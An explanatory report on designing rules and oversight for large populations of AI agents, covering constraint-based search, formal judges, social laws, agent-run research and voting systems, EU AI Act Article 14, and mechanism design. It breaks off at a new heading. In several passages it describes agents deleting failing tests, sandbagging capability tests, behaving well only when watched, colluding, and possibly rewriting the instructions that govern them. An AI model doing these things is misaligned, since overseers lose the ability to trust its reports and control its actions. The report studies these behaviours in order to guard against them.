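In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) borrows three levels of rules from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. Operational rules govern daily work, such as how many requests an agent may send. Collective-choice rules govern changes to the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may make those changes. In the company, the search works only on operational rules. Törnberg argues that people should keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, and that they should answer to those affected by their choices. Managers who decide alone how much risk to take with customers' data would not be answering to those customers.

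Baum and colleagues give a similar list: purposes, limits on what the agent may do, escalation triggers, and "considerations", the values an agent should apply when the rules don't settle a case. Considerations are the hardest to give to a search, because a search compares numbers. The company has to make each one part of the objective or a constraint, or leave it to a person. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a complete list. People write down what they can, look at what the agents did, and revise.

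### Why a constraint differs from a penalty

Suppose the search finds two configurations. Configuration A produces 100 units of useful work a week, with an expected harm of 3 units. Configuration B produces 80 units of work, with an expected harm of 0.5. The company could subtract a penalty for harm:

score = useful work − penalty × expected harm

With a penalty of 5, A scores 100 − 15 = 85 and B scores 80 − 2.5 = 77.5, so the search chooses A. If the company instead sets a harm limit of 1, A breaks the limit and the search chooses B. To find the penalty that would agree with the limit, set the two scores equal:

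100 − 3 × penalty = 80 − 0.5 × penalty, so penalty = 20 / 2.5 = 8

Any penalty above 8 selects B, so the company might choose 9. But the search keeps running, and it may find configuration C, which produces 150 units of work with a harm of 5. At a penalty of 9, C scores 105 and B only 75.5, so the search selects C, which does more harm than A. The limit of 1 still selects B. Under a penalty, enough useful work can make up for any amount of harm, and the right penalty depends on configurations that nobody has seen yet.

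The weakness of limits is that reducing harm below them doesn't improve a configuration's ranking. If configuration D produces 78 units of work and no harm, the search still selects B. The company can use both methods. The limit excludes A and C, and with a penalty of 5, D then scores 78 and B scores 77.5. A set of limits can also exclude every configuration, in which case people have to relax one of them or accept that they shouldn't run the agents.

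Expected harm is only an estimate. If B's figure of 0.5 comes from a few simulated runs, the true figure could be above 1, so the company should apply the limit to a cautious estimate. An expected harm of 0.5 could also mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 500 units, and a company that can't survive such a loss needs a separate limit for it.

### Weights are value judgements

A penalty of 5 means that one unit of harm counts as much as five units of work, and anything the objective leaves out has no weight. If a unit of work saves the company $1,000 and a unit of harm is an hour in which customters can't use its product, the company has valued that hour at $5,000. Engineers can estimate how many hours will be lost under each configuration, but they can't determine by testing how much an hour should count, especially when the company gets the savings and its customers bear the loss.

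Baum and colleagues expect careful people to disagree about such priorities and to be unsure of their own. The secretary's owner may not know how much she values confidentiality until she sees that the agent has forwarded an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a sensible reason. A company should therefore treat its first set of weights as a draft and record who chose them.

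### Ranked rules in plain language

People who would rather not put a number on everything can write rules in order of importance. The company's list might begin like this:

1. Never touch customer data.
2. Never submit a change that fails a security test.
3. Finish the task by the deadline.

An agent follows a lower rule only if it can do so without breaking a higher one. If security ranks above punctuality, for example, no amount of punctuality makes up for a security failure. Managers and inspectors can read and debate the ranked list of rules without any mathematics.

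The order can be too rigid, however. If a faulty security test blocks an urgent repair, the second rule keeps the product offline. Nobody can list every exception in advance, either. For example, the secretary may decline unexpected interview requests, but not one from a journalist who turns out to be an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues, who give this example, therefore want people to record the reasons behind a rule, so that an agent can recognise when the rule doesn't apply. This is hard for an agent, and they cite research in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the relevant facts from a lot of other detail.

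A written rule also doesn't stop an agent from breaking it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, or a malicious message may override it. If an agent's job is to summarise emails, its connection to the mailbox should let it read them but not send or delete them. Restricting access only works for powers the agent doesn't need. A coding agent has to submit changes, so it can always submit a bad one. The company still needs written rules for how agents use the powers they keep.

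### Properties that a solver can check

Some rules are exact enough for software to check. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a solver, a program that checks whether logical statements hold. The language model breaks a user's request into small factual questions. Ordinary software answers the questions it can from structured records, such as prices and dates, and the language model answers the rest. The language model then writes the rules in a formal language, and the solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

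In one of their examples, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The solver checks two statements:

- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

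The booking fails. A language model that judges the whole record at once might miss the one-day difference.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method, FormalJudge, on the work of seven agent models. Every method used Claude Opus 4.5 as its language model, and the figures below are averages over the seven agent models.

| What the judge had to assess | Language model alone | Language model that writes its own test scripts | FormalJudge |
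|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent used its tools safely | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Whether it met the user's requirements | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Whether it had fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The reported average gain over a language model alone is 16.6 per cent, though the detailed results work out at nearly 18 percentage points. In a separate test, a judge model with 7 billion parameters detected fabrication by agents ten times its size with over 90 per cent accuracy.

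These scores measure agreement with other AI systems. The reference answers came from a majority vote of three leading models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself, and language models share many mistakes. It is also unclear how much the solver contributes. Once the facts are fixed, checking that 750 is less than 800 doesn't require a formal proof, so much of the lead over test scripts may come from asking small questions instead of one large one.

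Most of the remaining errors arose when the language model translated the request into rules or extracted the facts. The solver can prove that a verdict follows from the facts and rules it receives, but not that those facts and rules are correct. If a company's rule is that no agent may access customer data, somebody still has to decide whether a log file containing one customer's email address counts as customer data.

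### Social laws

The trouble with the shared database came from many agents acting at once, so a rule to prevent it has to work for the whole group. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such rules in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A social law forbids every agent from taking certain actions in certain situations, as a traffic law forbids driving on the wrong side of the road. Designers set the law before the agents start, so the agents don't have to negotiate each time they meet. By their definition, a law is useful only if every agent can still reach its goals while the others obey, so a ban on all cars wouldn't qualify even though it would prevent collisions.

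A cap of 19 requests a minute for each agent would keep the total at 19,000 or less, below the 20,000 at which the database fails. But if an ordinary task needs 30 requests within one minute, no agent could do that task. The company could instead keep the old allowance of 50 and divide the agents into three groups that take turns using the database, one minute each. At most 334 agents would then use it at a time, sending up to 16,700 requests a minute. Every agent could do the task, although it might have to wait a couple of minutes.

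Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. This is one reason to search for good rules instead of the best ones. Their approach also assumes that designers know the agents' goals and that agents obey. The company can enforce turn-taking in the database, but it has no such way to make agents be honest with each other.

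### Controlling resources instead of tasks

People can also leave the agents' tasks open and control what the agents can work with. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system in which some ten thousand AI agents have done research under one person, called the mayor. That total includes every agent that has ever worked there, so fewer may be running at any one time.

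The mayor deals with a few hundred "principal investigators", which are agents with a lasting identity, a memory of their own work and a preferred approach to research. Some are mavericks, which avoid methods that others have tried. Followers extend work that already shows results, and skeptics propose replications and stress tests. Each belongs to a lab with a short mandate. Research money takes the form of credit, which pays for computing time, and the system distributes it in four steps:

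1. The mayor issues a call with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and sends it to chosen labs.
2. Each principal investigator in those labs either writes a proposal or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal independently. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
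4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the budget runs out.

A successful principal investigator then directs a group of about a hundred agents, which submits a report tracing the source of every number. The principal investigators occasionally present their results at a conference. Between conferences, the labs work separately so that they don't all settle on the same idea too early.

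The mayor governs through the calls, the choice of labs that receive each call, the review, and the size of the compute pool, and never assigns tasks. Labs have filed about 150 proposals, of which a few dozen have become projects. No person had to act between the opening of a call and the first reports. The mayor therefore has dozens of reports to read instead of ten thousand agents to watch, but doesn't see the decisions made inside a project. The skeptics check other labs' results, but they are also AI systems.

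Asaria and colleagues also give the agents a purpose, to advance their field, instead of a target. They argue that a system with a target tends to sacrifice whatever the target leaves out, whereas a researcher can count a negative result as a success. As a test, they asked a group of agents for proofs, checkable by hand, that would narrow the known range of a famously difficult number in combinatorics. The agents found none and reported where each method got stuck instead of inventing a proof. This is encouraging, but it is only one test. A search for configurations still needs a target, because it has to compare them by a number.

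The mayor's first direction was to improve the early training of language models. The labs themselves chose to study "growth", which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One lab found a small gain but couldn't say whether to count the computing used to train the small model. A different lab rebuilt the experiment with that computing included and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing. Other labs that tested the claim didn't all agree, and the mayor has opened another call to settle it.

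Nobody outside the project has reviewed these papers. Asaria and colleagues also haven't yet tested agents under a central planner, or agents with no organisation, on the same computing budget, so nobody can tell how much the calls and grants contributed.

They argue that a society of agents trying to improve its own institutions could eventually rewrite three of the four levers, because calls, invitations and judges' instructions are all text. They consider the fourth lever, the size of the compute pool, the natural point of human control because the agents could not change it. They haven't tested this.

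The pool limits how much computing power the agents can use, but not what they use it for. Agents that rewrote the judges' instructions could spend the whole budget on the wrong projects. The limit holds only if agents can't reach the accounting system or find computing power elsewhere. In one funded project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The credit rules did not cover what agents could see on those computers.

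An agent can write a proposal with almost no effort, and one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. To limit the number, Asaria and colleagues suggest charging an application fee or capping how many proposals each lab can submit. For scientific journals with AI authors, Törnberg suggests that those who run the agents earn credits through reviews and spend them on submissions, though he warns that this may produce superficial reviews.

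### Agents that write their own rules

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that agents write the working rules and people judge disputes afterwards. It is for agents that belong to many different owners and meet on the open internet, where no single authority could set the rules.

An agent that wants to divide up a large job needs at least five sponsors for its proposal. The agents debate the proposals and vote by ranking all of them. Software checks the winner against a constitution that people wrote and agents can't change, and then turns it into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms. Agents set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds in this way. People set the rules by which the system evaluates agents, including the formula that decides which agent gets a job:

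score = 0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

Suppose quality has a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.4, and two agents both fit a job perfectly, so that fit is 1. One has a reputation of 0.8 and asks for half the budget, so it scores 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. The other has a reputation of 0.5 and asks for a fifth of the budget, so it scores 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62, and the more reliable agent wins. With equal weights, they would tie at 0.65, and with any more weight on price, the cheaper one would win. The people who chose the weights therefore decided how much quality counts relative to price, even though the agents pass the laws.

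Every agent has a human owner who puts down a deposit. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, amend the constitution and take owners' deposits. Agents have no savings to lose, and the deposit partly solves this problem by putting the owner's money at risk. But the panel could take up a great deal of human time. In the company, all five inspectors would have to sit on every case. The panel's workload depends on how often agents misbehave, whereas the mayor can decide how many calls to issue.

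In their April 2026 paper, Ruan and Zhang describe their claims as "pre-registered hypotheses, not measured results". Their planned experiment also replaces the human panel with fixed decision rules, so it won't show whether people could keep up with the cases.

### Does setting the terms count as oversight?

Baum and colleagues argue that people who set the rules for agents still control what the agents do, provided that the agents respond to those rules. For example, if the owner of an AI secretary writes that students come first, the secretary has to start behaving differently. A company can test this by changing a rule and checking whether its agents' behaviour changes. People must also be able to express their reasons in the rules, change the rules quickly, and compare the agents' work with them, which they can't do if the system produces more explanations than anyone can read.

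One objection is that this could create an illusion of control. A company can keep well-written rules, complete logs and a calendar of reviews that have no effect on what its agents do. Baum and colleagues concede that their approach makes such a pretence easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They also admit that regular inspection and revision take a lot of time, and the company's inspectors still have the same 200 hours. Without support, Baum and colleagues say, people will fail at this work even if the technology works.

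Another objection is that people can write the rules carefully and still be unlucky, because harm may come from a case they could not have foreseen. Baum and colleagues respond that the person in charge still owes an explanation for any harm it was her role to guard against, but deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This distinction is fair in principle, but in practice others may not keep explanation and blame apart. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. An inspector with 200 agents would be especially at risk of this.

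For the company, the greatest limitation of this work is its scope. Baum and colleagues consider one person supervising one or more agents, and they exclude systems in which agents negotiate with each other. They also doubt that today's agents meet their conditions. They conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents that can't meet these conditions rather than lower the standard.

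### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

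- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it did
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

Article 26 adds a duty for the organisations that use such systems, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

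Article 14 sets no maximum oversight ratio and doesn't require a person to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues conclude that when an action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk, a person must be able to intervene beforehand, for example to confirm a payment, and not just review it afterwards. They suggest holding back only the steps that depend on the pending decision, so that agents don't stand idle. Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight compatible with Article 14, as an addition to the power to intervene. No official interpretation settles the matter. Nannini and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

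The company's 1,000 coding agents would probably fall outside Article 14. Nannini and colleagues list the legal duties for common kinds of agent, and they place coding agents in none of the high-risk categories. If the company also used agents to screen job applications, those agents would be high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

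## How does an automated search find rules for a population of agents?

Once people have set the objective and the constraints, the search looks for the governing configuration that best meets the objective within the constraints. The text of a configuration isn't enough to show how well it will work, because agents respond to their rules. A rule that works well at first may work badly once the agents have learned what it rewards.

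### A problem inside a problem

Written out, the task is to

choose a configuration c that maximises the expected value of the objective,
subject to two conditions: every constraint holds, and the agents behave as they would after adapting to c

If agents pursue rewards, each one does whatever earns it the most under c, so the second condition contains its own optimisation problem. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) call this a nested problem in *The AI Economist*, where they use machine learning to design taxes. They look for the tax rates that maximise social welfare when all taxpayers do what is best for themselves at those rates.

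The search runs two loops. The inner loop keeps the configuration fixed while the agents adapt to it. The outer loop measures the result, changes the configuration and starts the inner loop again.

A small example shows why the inner loop matters. Two agents want the same slot on a computer. Each agent's job is worth either 1 or 3, with equal odds, and only the agent knows which. If the company draws lots, the slot produces 2 on average. If it gives the slot to the agent that claims the higher value and both are honest, the slot produces 3 whenever at least one job is worth 3, which happens three times in four, so the average is

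0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5

But the agents lose nothing by claiming more, so both soon learn to claim 3 every time. The company then has to draw lots between them, and the average falls back to 2. A search that stopped after the first day would record 2.5 and keep the rule.

Old records can't replace the inner loop, because data from one policy don't show how people would respond to a different one. Economists call this the Lucas critique. If the company's logs come from a period of frequent audits, they will contain few violations, and a search that relied on them might treat the audits as unnecessary.

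The inner loop makes each trial slow. The company's objective is the number of changes still in use without a fault after 30 days, so a trial that measures it takes more than a month, and 100 trials in a row would take over eight years. Simulating the company and using a quicker measure of success shortens the trials, but the search still needs enough data to distinguish a real improvement from luck. If one configuration has a fault rate of 5 per cent and another 4 per cent, the search needs about 3,400 changes under each before the difference is twice its standard error, a measure of chance variation. Each configuration would need 68 agents working for a week to make that many changes. The search can therefore test only a tiny share of the nearly ten million possible configurations.

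Changing the rules and the agents at the same time would be faster, but it can make both unstable. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of machine-learned rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that if both learn at similar speeds, the rules always suit the way the agents used to behave. They compare this to two pedestrians who collide because both step aside in the same direction. A common remedy is to let the agents adapt quickly in the inner loop and change the rules slowly, over many batches of agents.

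### Calculating honest rules

For small problems, a computer can calculate the best rules without running any trials. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, proposed this approach, which became known as automated mechanism design. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for people who have private information and may lie about it. Economists had mostly looked for rules that work in many situations, but in automated mechanism design a computer designs rules for each particular situation.

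The computer needs a list of the possible outcomes, what each agent might privately want, how likely each possibility is, and how much each outcome would be worth to each agent. It then has to find the probability that each outcome should have for every combination of claims the agents could make. In the slot example, the agents can make four combinations of claims, and for each one the computer sets each agent's probability of getting the slot.

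It then adds conditions that make honesty the best choice. If the slot goes to the higher claim, with a draw when the claims are equal, and the other agent is honest, a high claim wins 75 per cent of the time and a low claim 25 per cent. The company can charge for claims in computing credit, which the agents could otherwise spend on later jobs. Honesty then requires:

- for an agent whose job is worth 1: 0.25 × 1 − charge for a low claim ≥ 0.75 × 1 − charge for a high claim
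- for an agent whose job is worth 3: 0.75 × 3 − charge for a high claim ≥ 0.25 × 3 − charge for a low claim

If low claims are free, the expected charge for a high claim has to be between 0.5 and 1.5. A lower charge would let an agent with an unimportant job gain by exaggerating the job's importance, and a higher charge would let an agent with an important job gain by pretending the job is unimportant. Within this range, the company gets the full 2.5.

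Agents that are free to stay away also need a reason to take part. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists this condition, called individual rationality, alongside honesty. An agent with a job worth 1 can expect 0.25 from the slot, so the company can't charge more than 0.25 for a low claim without driving the agent away. The condition matters when the agents belong to different owners, since a company can order its own agents to take part.

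Conitzer and Sandholm's paper excludes charges, partly because software agents may have no way to pay. Without charges, the company in the slot example would have to draw lots again, because every agent wants the slot and would make whichever claim had better odds. Charges that keep claims honest are therefore worth 0.5 per slot to the company, but only if the agents care about credit.

### How much honesty to ask for

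The calculation above assumes that the other agent is honest. Under this standard, which economists call Bayes–Nash equilibrium, honesty is each agent's best choice as long as the others are honest. A stricter standard, dominant strategies, requires honesty to be best whatever the others claim.

Suppose an agent pays only if it makes a high claim and wins the slot. A high claim wins 75 per cent of the time, so an expected charge of 0.5 to 1.5 means a price of about 0.67 to 2. At a price of 0.8, honesty is best for an agent that expects the other to be honest. But if it expects the other to claim 3 every time, an agent with a job worth 1 never gets the slot by being honest. If it lies, it wins half the time and gains 0.2 with each win, so it will lie too. Only a price between 1 and 1.5 makes honesty best in every case. A company that doesn't know what its agents believe about one another would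 be wise to stay within that range.

According to a result called the revelation principle, a search limited to honest rules won't miss a better rule that works even though agents lie. Conitzer and Sandholm explain this with a layer of software between the agents and the original rule. Each agent tells the software the truth, and the software submits to the original rule whatever lie would have served that agent best. The outcome is the same as before, but the agent no longer has a reason to lie.

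In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of an incentive-compatible rule for AI agents. Two agents each want as much of a cake as possible, while their user wants it divided equally. If the agent that cuts the cake has to choose its piece last, it will cut two equal pieces, even though it cares only about its own share. The researchers suggest that automated methods could search for such rules whenever people's needs change.

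### Why a lottery is easier to calculate than a fixed choice

Conitzer and Sandholm show that allowing a rule to use lotteries can make it better than one that always picks a fixed outcome. In a version of their example, agent 1 is equally likely to have a small or a large job, and the company must choose one of three schedules.

| Schedule | Value to agent 1 with a small job | Value to agent 1 with a large job | Value to agent 2 |
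|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the company knew the size of the job, it would choose C for a small job and A for a large one, for an average of 6. But if it applied this rule to agent 1's reports, agent 1 would always say that its job was large, because A is worth 1 to it even when the job is small. The best honest rule without a lottery chooses B for a small job and A for a large one, for an average of 5. With a lottery, the company can toss a coin between B and C when the job is small. Agent 1 then expects 1 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie, and the average rises to 5.5.

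Lotteries also make the best rule much easier to find. The objective and the honesty conditions contain only sums of probabilities multiplied by known values, so the task is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Any blend of two honest lottery rules is also honest, so the computer can move gradually from one rule to a better one. Without lotteries, every probability must be 0 or 1, so a blend of two different rules is no longer an allowed rule. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best fixed rule is NP-complete even with two agents, so, as with social laws, no known method is fast for every large case.

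Even the linear program becomes too large when there are many agents. If each agent can make either a high or a low claim, 20 agents can make more than a million combinations of claims, and for 1,000 agents the number has 302 digits. If the 1,000 agents are interchangeable, the computer only needs to count how many make a high claim, which leaves 1,001 cases. But a company whose agents do different jobs can't simplify the problem so easily. The method also requires numbers that the company may not have, such as how much an agent values each outcome.

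### When nobody knows what an agent wants or can do

The slot example assumes that the company knows what the agents can do and that they will use the slot as intended. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, the designer knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its abilities, and the agent acts as well as making claims. The rules therefore have to make both honesty and obedience worthwhile for the agent. They also have to deter it from combining two violations, for example by hiding abilities in a test and then using them at work.

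A model that can break into a server can fail a hacking test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that can't break in has no way to pass. A good test result therefore shows the minimum an agent can do, while a bad result is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The paper counts any behaviour that affects an agent's later treatment as a kind of report, including test scores, proposals and track records. The agent doesn't have to understand this effect, because if developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the models that remain may be the ones that misbehave only when unobserved.

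Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds. For problems of limited size, they give an exact test of whether any system of rewards could make an agent follow a given plan of behaviour. A linear program can run this test quickly, but finding the best plan is hard in general.

The sandbagging example can be put in terms of computing budgets. Each job needs between $0 and $1,000 of computing, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows what a job needs but prefers to spend a certain amount more, called its bias. The company can't see what the job needs, so it sets a spending cap. A tight cap limits overspending but leaves too little for the largest jobs. If the company measures its loss by squared error, the best cap for an agent with a known bias is either $1,000 minus the bias or the most the agent can spend, whichever is lower.

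Suppose weak agents can spend at most $800 and have a bias of $100, while strong agents can spend the full $1,000 and have a bias of $400. The company would like to cap the weak agents at $800 and the strong ones at $600, but the strong agents would then fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. If the two kinds are equally common, the company does best by capping all agents at about $708, so the test is useless.

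Now suppose the biases are reversed. The best caps are then $600 for the weak agents and $900 for the strong ones. A strong agent gains nothing by hiding its ability, and a weak one can't pass the test, so the company does as well as if it knew everything. Whether capability tests are useful for setting permissions therefore depends on whether stronger models are better or worse aligned. The paper works out both cases but doesn't specify which describes real models.

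A single cap works at least as well as any menu of options if all the agents are equally able, only their biases are unknown, and no agent's bias is too large. The paper also finds that better alignment and better knowledge of an agent's bias make each other more valuable. The company gives a better-aligned agent more freedom, so judging that agent correctly matters more.

### Using one agent to control another

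In some of the paper's results, the company uses agents to discipline each other. If agents with different preferences or abilities also have different beliefs about their peers, the company can score each agent's report against the others' reports. With large enough rewards, this can make honest, obedient behaviour an equilibrium for any plan the agents can carry out. But the company has to know what each kind of agent believes, and the rewards may have to be very large. In the training experiment on rare audits, very large penalties made learning erratic. The agents could also collude in a different equilibrium, a problem Bergemann and colleagues leave to later work.

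The scalable oversight example has a weak AI overseer and a strong agent. The overseer can't do the job itself, but it can tell how biased the agent is, perhaps from reading its reasoning. The overseer has a bias of its own, which the company knows. The company can give it one of three powers:

- It can approve the agent or replace its decision with a fixed default.
- It can choose which actions the agent may take.
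- It can set the agent's rewards.

In the budget example, suppose the overseer prefers to spend $100 too much. The agent usually has no bias but sometimes prefers to spend $300 too much. The paper's formulas give the following typical errors (the square root of the average squared error):

| Chance that the agent is biased | Approve or replace | Choose permitted actions | Set rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
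| 5% | $67 | $75 | $100 |
| 10% | $95 | $93 | $100 |
| 20% | $134 | $122 | $100 |

An overseer that sets rewards always gets the amount it wants, which is $100 too much. An overseer that can only approve or reject the agent would approve it even with the $300 bias, because a fixed budget of $500 for every job would be worse. Setting rewards is worse than approval if the agent is rarely biased, but better if it is often biased. Giving the overseer more power therefore helps only when the agent's bias is a bigger problem than the overseer's own.

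Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward schedules that removes both biases. The overseer reports the agent's bias, and the corresponding schedule cancels it. Each schedule also permits two extreme actions, far outside the normal range. If the overseer misreports the bias, the agent will sometimes prefer one of them. The overseer would dislike this enough to report truthfully. The company only has to know the largest bias the overseer could have.

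This is clever, but it is hard to imagine a company using it. The extreme actions have to be real options, so a slight error in the overseer's estimate could cause the outcome the company wants to prevent. The paper tests none of this on real models and describes its examples as deliberately simplified. Its results on which power to give an overseer seem more useful, since a company can compare the likely size of the two biases even if it can't measure them exactly.

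### A tax system designed by machine learning

For problems too large to solve by calculation, researchers began to train neural networks to make the rules. In the AI Economist, an early and well-known example, Zheng and colleagues built a simulated world in which 4 or 10 agents collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Agents differed in how much they earned from a house, so the skilled ones became builders and the others sold them materials. Each run lasted ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents. The planner could see the agents' trades but not their skills.

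Both the agents and the planner learned by reinforcement learning. The agents tried to earn as much as possible after tax for as little work as possible. The planner's objective was either a welfare measure that gave more weight to the poor or the product of equality and productivity. To keep both learning processes stable, the researchers first let the agents learn without labour costs or taxes, then introduced both gradually. The first taxes were highly random, so that the agents experienced many rates before the planner began to optimise them.

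The researchers first checked the method on a simple economy in which each agent made one decision. It found nearly the same taxes as a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in that setting. In the more complex world, it did better than the formula:

| | Gain in welfare over the Saez tax | Gain in equality × productivity over the Saez tax |
|---|---|---|
| 4 agents | 8% | 12% |
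| 10 agents | 2% | 8.6% |

An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47 per cent more equality than a free market with 11 per cent less productivity.

The Saez formula did worse because it treats each agent's response to taxes as independent of the others'. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder also reduced the incomes of the poorest agents, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. A standard estimate from the tax records put the agents' sensitivity to taxes at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3. Similarly, a company that estimated from its logs how each agent responds to a new limit would miss how one agent's response affects the agents that depend on it.

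The agents also found a way to pay less tax by moving income from one year to another so that more of it fell into low brackets. The planner still beat the other tax systems because it learned while the agents were doing this.

The result is far from a policy a government could adopt. The training used a billion samples for a world of at most ten agents, and the gains were smaller with ten than with four. Zheng and colleagues write that they can't give an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules. Tacchetti and colleagues note that rates in the original study exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for low earners, and they think voters would be unlikely to accept this. An earlier test with human players had somewhat equivocal results.

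### Rules chosen by votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes an AI system that learned from people's votes which rules they preferred. In each of 10 rounds, four players received coins, which they could keep or put in a common fund. One player received 10 coins a round, and the others often received fewer. The fund grew, and the AI system then decided how to divide it among the players.

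Suppose that the rich player gives 5 of 10 coins, the three poor players each give all of their 3 coins, and the fund grows by half, from 14 coins to 21. Three traditional principles would divide it like this:

| Principle | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (strict egalitarian) | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| In proportion to coins given (libertarian) | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| In proportion to the share of one's coins given (liberal egalitarian) | 3 | 6 |

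Equal shares reward players who give nothing, and contributions fell over time when people played under this rule. Paying players in proportion to the coins they give lets the rich player increase their lead, which the other three dislike.

Training the system with live players would have been too expensive, so Tacchetti and colleagues recorded people playing under ordinary rules and trained neural networks to imitate both their play and their votes. The AI system then learned to win the votes of these imitations. Finally, new groups of people played under its rule and a rival rule and voted for the one they preferred.

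The rule it learned was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid back very little to players who gave less than about half their coins. It won more votes than the traditional rules or the decisions of people who took the same role.

The imitations had learned from people who had never played under the new rule, so they might have responded to it differently from real players. A later project therefore repeated the cycle of recording, imitating and redesigning. It started from a random rule and, after about seven cycles, produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. A company with AI agents has an advantage because it can test its rules on copies of the agents themselves.

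Votes also have limits as an objective. Under majority rule, three poor players can always outvote a rich one, and in a larger group the majority might choose a rule that badly harms a minority. Players who know that their behaviour will shape the rule can also act strategically to influence it. Winning the votes of the company's coding agents would make little sense as an objective, because the managers want working code.

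Neural networks are also hard to inspect. "Democratic AI" used a system without memory so that people could describe its rule simply. This made the rule easier to understand but limited what the system could do.

### Letting a language model edit the rules

Language-model agents can follow rules in plain language, so a search can work on the text directly. One language model acts as an editor and proposes changes to the written rules, and the agents try them out. A typical search goes through these steps:

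1. People write a first set of rules and mark the parts that no edit may change.
2. Agents work under the rules on a batch of test tasks, while separate software records the score and any broken constraints.
3. The editor reads the rules, the score and some transcripts of the agents' work, and proposes an edit.
4. Agents work on a similar batch under the edited rules.
5. The search rejects the edit if it breaks a constraint. Otherwise, it keeps the version with the better score and returns to step 3.

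For example, the company's rules may let an agent submit a change once all the tests pass. The editor finds in the transcripts that some agents delete failing tests, so it proposes that an inspector confirm every change to the tests. Faults fall from 5 to 4 per cent, but the search rejects the rule because it needs 230 inspector hours a week and the limit is 200. The editor then proposes that an inspector confirm only the deletion of a test. This takes 195 hours and prevents most of the same faults, so the search keeps it.

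This works better than random editing because the transcripts can show the editor why a set of rules did badly, while a score shows only that it did. Neural networks usually learn through many tiny adjustments to numbers, but there is no equally simple way to adjust a sentence, so a good guess from the editor can save many trials. Many searches also keep several versions of the rules and combine parts of them, because an edit that looks worse at first may lead to something better.

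The inner loop is much shorter than in the AI Economist because the agents can follow a new rule as soon as they read it, without training. Each trial therefore takes less compute, but a short trial records only the agents' first response, which can mislead the search, as it did in the slot example.

A version can also get the best score by luck. Suppose the editor writes 20 versions, all with a true fault rate of 5 per cent, and the company tests each on 400 changes. The luckiest version will typically show a fault rate of about 3 per cent, although it is no better than the rest. The company should therefore test the winner again on new tasks before trusting its score.

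A linear program can prove that its rule is honest and that no better one exists, given the numbers it received. A search by edits can show only that the agents behaved well in the tests. The company can make the tests harder by telling some agents to cheat, but if the editor and the agents run on the same model, the editor may overlook the same loopholes as the agents.

The search can also find rules that raise the score without improving the product, such as one that tells agents to split every change into ten small ones. An inspector who reads that rule has a good chance of seeing the problem, but she would not if the same strategy were encoded in a neural network's weights.

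## What happened when rules for language-model agents were found by search?

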